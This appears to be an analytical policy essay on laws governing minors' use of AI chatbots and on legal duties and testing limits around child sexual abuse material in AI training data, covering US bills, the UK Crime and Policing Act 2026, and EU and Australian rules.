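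The GUARD Act, a federal bill, would ban minors from AI companions, require age verification and make it a crime to knowingly provide minors with chatbots that can produce sexual content. The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would instead let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off notifications.

Britain's Online Safety Act requires services that publish pornography, including AI-generated pornography, to use highly effective age checks. The act was written mainly for search engines and services where users share content with each other, so it fits private chatbot conversations poorly. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties cover material such as CSAM, so they would not by themselves stop a chatbot from writing lawful erotica for a 14-year-old.

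The European Union has no law specifically on chatbots and minors. Its AI Act prohibits systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm, and requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions.

Australia has the most direct rules on sexual chat between chatbots and minors. Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companies whose companion chatbots can hold sexually explicit conversations to check users' ages and keep children out of those conversations. Companies that break the codes face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Australia's separate ban on social media accounts for under-16s does not cover ordinary chatbots.

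### Who should carry the burden

ITIF, which receives funding from technology companies, opposes age checks for all users, restrictions on content and bans on chatbots for minors. Ambrose argues that legislators are reusing ideas that already failed on social media. She says these measures inconvenience adults, force companies to collect more personal data and cut children off from useful tools. She also warns that complying with differing state laws will be costly.

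Her main alternative is a "child flag", which a parent would turn on once, when setting up a child's device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content on flagged devices. Adults would not have to prove their age.

With the flag, adults would be mistaken for minors only if they used a child's device. But if parents set it for 60% of the 10 million minors in the example, 4 million would go unprotected, four times as many as with the predictor. Those 4 million would probably include many of the children whose parents pay least attention to what they do online. The flag would therefore work better alongside prediction than in place of it.

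Child-safety groups want companies to take more responsibility for protecting minors. In 2025, Common Sense Media sponsored a stricter California bill that would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots foreseeably capable of harms including sexually explicit conversation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying it could amount to a ban on minors' use of these tools. The groups can also cite evidence that some parental tools work poorly. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's test of ChatGPT for Teens, 450 prompts triggered only two parent alerts.

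ITIF is right that a universal ID check would put many adults' privacy at risk to protect a smaller number of children. But its case against restricting content is weak for sexual role-play. A child loses nothing useful when a chatbot declines to act as a lover but still answers questions about puberty, as ChatGPT did in the tests. A rule limited to sexual role-play would not require anyone to judge which topics are suitable for children.

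Weiner (2026), in *Kids’ AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms*, favours comprehensive data-privacy law and large civil penalties for companies that injure children, to change their business models. Penalties would let each company choose its own method of age assurance and make it pay for choosing badly. But a family would first have to show that a chatbot had harmed their child, which is hard to prove because research on harm is so limited.

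## Legal duties over training data and the limits on testing

A developer who discovers an abuse image in a training dataset is holding something that it is a crime to possess, even if the aim was to find such images and delete them. Staff usually can't open the file to check whether the filter was right, or keep it to improve the filter. They also can't ask the finished model for similar images to see whether the cleaning worked, because producing CSAM is a crime too. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, the published version of their paper on child safety, set out who may do what, mainly under US law:

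| | General public | AI developers | Hotlines such as NCMEC | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold CSAM | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Use fingerprints of known CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train a model on CSAM | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

The exceptions for developers are narrow. In some cases they may compute numerical summaries of CSAM found on their own platforms and use those summaries to train a detector. For anything more, they must work with a hotline or the police, as OpenAI did for its classifier.

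No single organisation has the permission, models and expertise needed to test whether a model can produce CSAM. The police are allowed to generate CSAM to test a model, but might lack the money or technical skill. Hotlines hold CSAM images but are not allowed to test what a generator can produce. An outside researcher counts as a member of the public unless one of these organisations helps, as the Canadian centre and NCMEC helped Thiel.

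### What US law requires of a company that finds abuse images

Under US federal law, possession is a crime only if the person knows what the material is. A company that scraped an abuse image by accident has not committed the offence, but it can no longer claim ignorance once a scan finds the image. The law gives a defence to someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. That might help a person who stumbled on a picture online, but a scan of a web-scale dataset can find thousands of matches, which is too many to qualify.

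An online service that learns of apparent CSAM must report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline and preserve the reported material for a year. According to Kale and colleagues, these duties apply to both AI developers and the platforms that host AI tools. Federal law protects companies from most lawsuits and criminal charges over this reporting and storage, with exceptions for reckless or intentional wrongdoing. A university group that assembles a dataset may not count as an online service, in which case it has neither the duties nor the protection.

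The reporting law doesn't require anyone to search, and a company that scans its training data takes on more legal burdens than one that doesn't. A company that never scans has nothing to report, no copies to guard and no knowledge that could make an accidental download a crime. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but skipping an optional scan probably doesn't count as deliberate ignorance.

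### The Senate bill on screening

In July 2025, Senators John Cornyn, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*. It would give NIST a year to publish a voluntary framework for detecting, removing and reporting CSAM in scraped datasets. The bill would protect developers and data collectors from lawsuits for doing these things as the framework describes, except in cases of intentional misconduct, malice, gross negligence or reckless disregard of a substantial risk of injury. It would not change existing reporting duties, so companies would still have no duty to search for CSAM.

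As of June 2026, LegiList's tracking page, *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, listed no action on the bill after the day it was introduced, when the Senate referred it to the commerce committee. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### Whether companies that check should have legal protection

Supporters expect the bill to lead more companies to check their training data for CSAM. Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) says it would encourage developers to identify, remove and report known CSAM, and argues that technology companies often unwittingly give offenders the tools they use. The reasoning about incentives is sound, but companies that check their data risk bad publicity as well as lawsuits. LAION took the blame for a problem that other developers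 probably share, and a liability shield would not have protected it from the bad publicity.

Critics fear that companies would handle the material carelessly and that victims would lose a way to hold those companies accountable. An unsigned congress.wiki summary, *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, lists privacy intrusions and reduced civil accountability among the bill's risks.

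Careless handling is the easier problem to solve, because the legal protection covers only work that follows NIST's framework. If the framework required secure storage and human review, a company would lose that protection by leaving flagged images on a shared drive, or by sending NCMEC a million unreviewed matches, as Amazon did. If the framework were vague, the company might stay protected in both cases.

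The bill leaves unclear whether victims could hold a company accountable for training on images of their abuse. Federal law lets victims sue people who knowingly possess such images. If a company follows the framework but misses an image and trains a generator on it, the victim's complaint would be about the training, which the shield doesn't mention. But the company could argue that the complaint is about a failure to detect the image, and a court would have to decide. The bill also doesn't require anyone to tell victims that their images were in a dataset.

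In other ways the bill's protection is too narrow. It bars any "cause of action", which normally means a civil claim, so a company would probably still risk prosecution for possession. It also covers only AI developers and people who specialise in preparing training data. An outside auditor like Thiel would get no protection, even though outsiders uncovered the abuse images in both LAION-5B and NudeNet. A better bill would protect anyone who checks a dataset in good faith from prosecution for briefly holding the material, and leave victims free to sue over what a company trained on.

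### Disclosure and reporting rules elsewhere

The European Union relies more on disclosure. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, and the European Commission's 2025 template asks for a general description of how they removed illegal material. Kale and colleagues want governments to make developers disclose whether they filtered their training data for CSAM. They cite the Commission and eSafety, Australia's online-safety regulator, as examples.

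A yes without details would give the public little information. Thorn's report suggests that Mistral and Google could both answer yes, although Mistral runs a general nudity filter and Google uses hash matching and specialised classifiers. Disclosure would be more useful if companies also described their method and estimated how much it misses.

The EU has also spent years negotiating a Child Sexual Abuse Regulation for online services. It had not passed as of September 2026, when the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) was campaigning for it.

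In Britain, new rules require certain services on which users share content to report child abuse material to the National Crime Agency, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports*. The rules probably don't apply to a developer who finds an abuse image in a web crawl, because a crawl isn't content that users share on a service.

Britain may also require checks on the age and consent of people who appear in pornography. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers until late April 2027 to report on the role of internet services in such checks, according to the UK government's online copy of the act. Ministers can then impose the checks by regulation. A developer who scraped the pictures still wouldn't get records of the checks, but fewer of the pictures should show minors.

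### Safety methods that need harmful examples

Kale and colleagues argue that ordinary AI safety research assumes researchers can obtain and produce the material they want to prevent. For CSAM, the law blocks almost all research of this kind. The lack of examples and shared test sets that holds back CSAM classifiers also affects other methods. Red teaming involves sending a model harmful requests and studying the results to find its weaknesses. Even methods for making a model resist harmful fine-tuning often train it on the forbidden task first, so that it learns to fail.

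A company may lawfully write malicious software and use it to train a model to recognise such code, and leading laboratories do. They cannot lawfully do the same with child sexual abuse images, so developers either test their image generators with harmless substitutes or avoid such tests.

The paper opens with a figure of more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material that NCMEC received in the first half of 2025. The figure is misleading because most of those reports were probably of matches Amazon found in training data. The paper's argument about research methods doesn't depend on it.

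The case for new child-safety methods is strongest for open models that people run at home, because a company's safeguards on its own service don't affect them. Kale and colleagues report that most AI-generated abuse material comes from open-source models. They also consider the view that child safety only needs more consistent use of existing methods. The Grok scandal supports this view for services that companies run, because sexualised images became much rarer within weeks once xAI added restrictions.

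### Stand-ins and tests that produce no images

Kale and colleagues tested their own harmless stand-in by training diffusion models on celebrity photographs. Some showed blond people and others showed people wearing glasses, but none showed blond people wearing glasses. The models could still generate a blond person with glasses if the training set was above a critical size. This agrees with Okawa and colleagues' experiment on coloured shapes.

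Like Creţu and colleagues' test with glasses, this doesn't show how often a model would produce CSAM. To learn how well a stand-in predicts that rate, someone would have to measure both on the same model, which almost nobody may lawfully do.

Another option is to assess a model without producing a finished picture. Software could judge a partly denoised image and stop generation there, much as Yang and colleagues' classifier did at step 5 of 50. Researchers could also examine the model's internal workings for the parts that combine children with adult content, and reduce the influence of those parts. Kale and colleagues call for work on both approaches, but say that nobody has yet explored using a model's internal workings to audit its ability to produce CSAM.

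Stopping a test before the image is finished may not solve the legal problem, because Kale and colleagues say that directly prompting for CSAM is itself illegal in the United States. The August 2026 appeals ruling probably doesn't help, since it concerned possession at home. Testers would also need to know which early signs lead to an illegal image. Researchers can learn this from harmless stand-ins, but they then have to guess how well the results apply to illegal images.

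### Authorised testing in the United Kingdom

Kale and colleagues' third proposal is to let vetted institutions test models under strict controls. The UK has gone furthest towards this. The IWF (2025) explained that this is needed because testers could commit an offence if they inadvertently created an abuse image while checking a product. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) adds that developers therefore can't identify when their safeguards fail or check that a fix has worked.

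The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers create a defence, by regulation, for people they authorise to test whether a technology can produce prohibited material or was made to do so. The defence can also cover tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but ministers choose the testers without a vote. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover their costs. The regulations may also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

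This power came into force on June 29, 2026, two months after the act became law, under the UK government's commencement rules. But it only lets ministers make regulations, and nobody has the defence until they do. As of early December 2026, they don't appear to have made any regulations or authorised anyone.

The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The AI Security Institute, a government research body, expects a small number of organisations to do the testing. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the institute says that it and the Home Office will consult experts on how to prevent leaks and protect the researchers' wellbeing.

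Testing will be voluntary. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said it would ensure that AI systems "can be made safe at the source", according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025). Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the change but wanted testing to be mandatory. The charity has a point, because the companies most willing to apply for authorisation are probably not the ones whose models most need testing.

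Even an authorised tester must create more illegal images to estimate more precisely how often a model produces them. If the tester stops at the first such image, and it appears on the 100th attempt, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 4,000 to one in 27, with 95% confidence. Continuing until there were ten such images would narrow the range, so that the top was only about 3.6 times the bottom. One careful experiment of this kind, run alongside a harmless stand-in, could still be very valuable, because it would show everyone else how far to trust the stand-in.

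A British authorisation would not protect a tester from prosecution in other countries. AISI acknowledges that checks on a model before release can't fully prevent misuse, especially of open-weight models that offenders run on their own machines. Tests would reveal more about the risk of such misuse if they included fine-tuning, and the authorisation's conditions will have to specify whether testers may do that.

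### The offence for tools that produce abuse images

A model that an offender has fine-tuned to produce CSAM contains numbers, not pictures, so British laws on abuse images didn't cover it. The UK government says that offenders sell these models for significant profits, and that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found a collection of them imitating 128 named victims of abuse.

The 2026 act criminalises making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The term covers programs, electronic information and services, so it can apply to a website as well as a model file. Company directors can be personally guilty if they consent to the offence or knowingly allow it. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the offence also covers tools for making some drawings and other non-photographic images, while the Scottish version covers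 only tools for making photographs and images that look like them.

The offence was not yet in force when the UK government updated its online copy of the act on August 25, 2026. It was still legal then to possess the models, but not the abuse images they produced. Ministers in London, Scottish ministers and Northern Ireland's justice department must each set the date the offence takes effect in their part of the UK.

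The UK government says the offence won't criminalise ordinary AI developers, and the wording supports this. The offence covers only things someone made or adapted "for use for creating" abuse images, or for helping to create them. A general image generator that offenders misuse doesn't meet that description, even if its developer cleaned the training data badly. A safety researcher who keeps an offender's model to study it does possess such a thing, but the government's text provides a defence for people who can prove they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime.

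A service that stores users' files isn't liable for hosting such a model if it doesn't know the model is there, but it must remove the file promptly once it knows. This is fair to services that can't inspect every upload, but like the US law on reporting, it gives companies little reason to look for these models.
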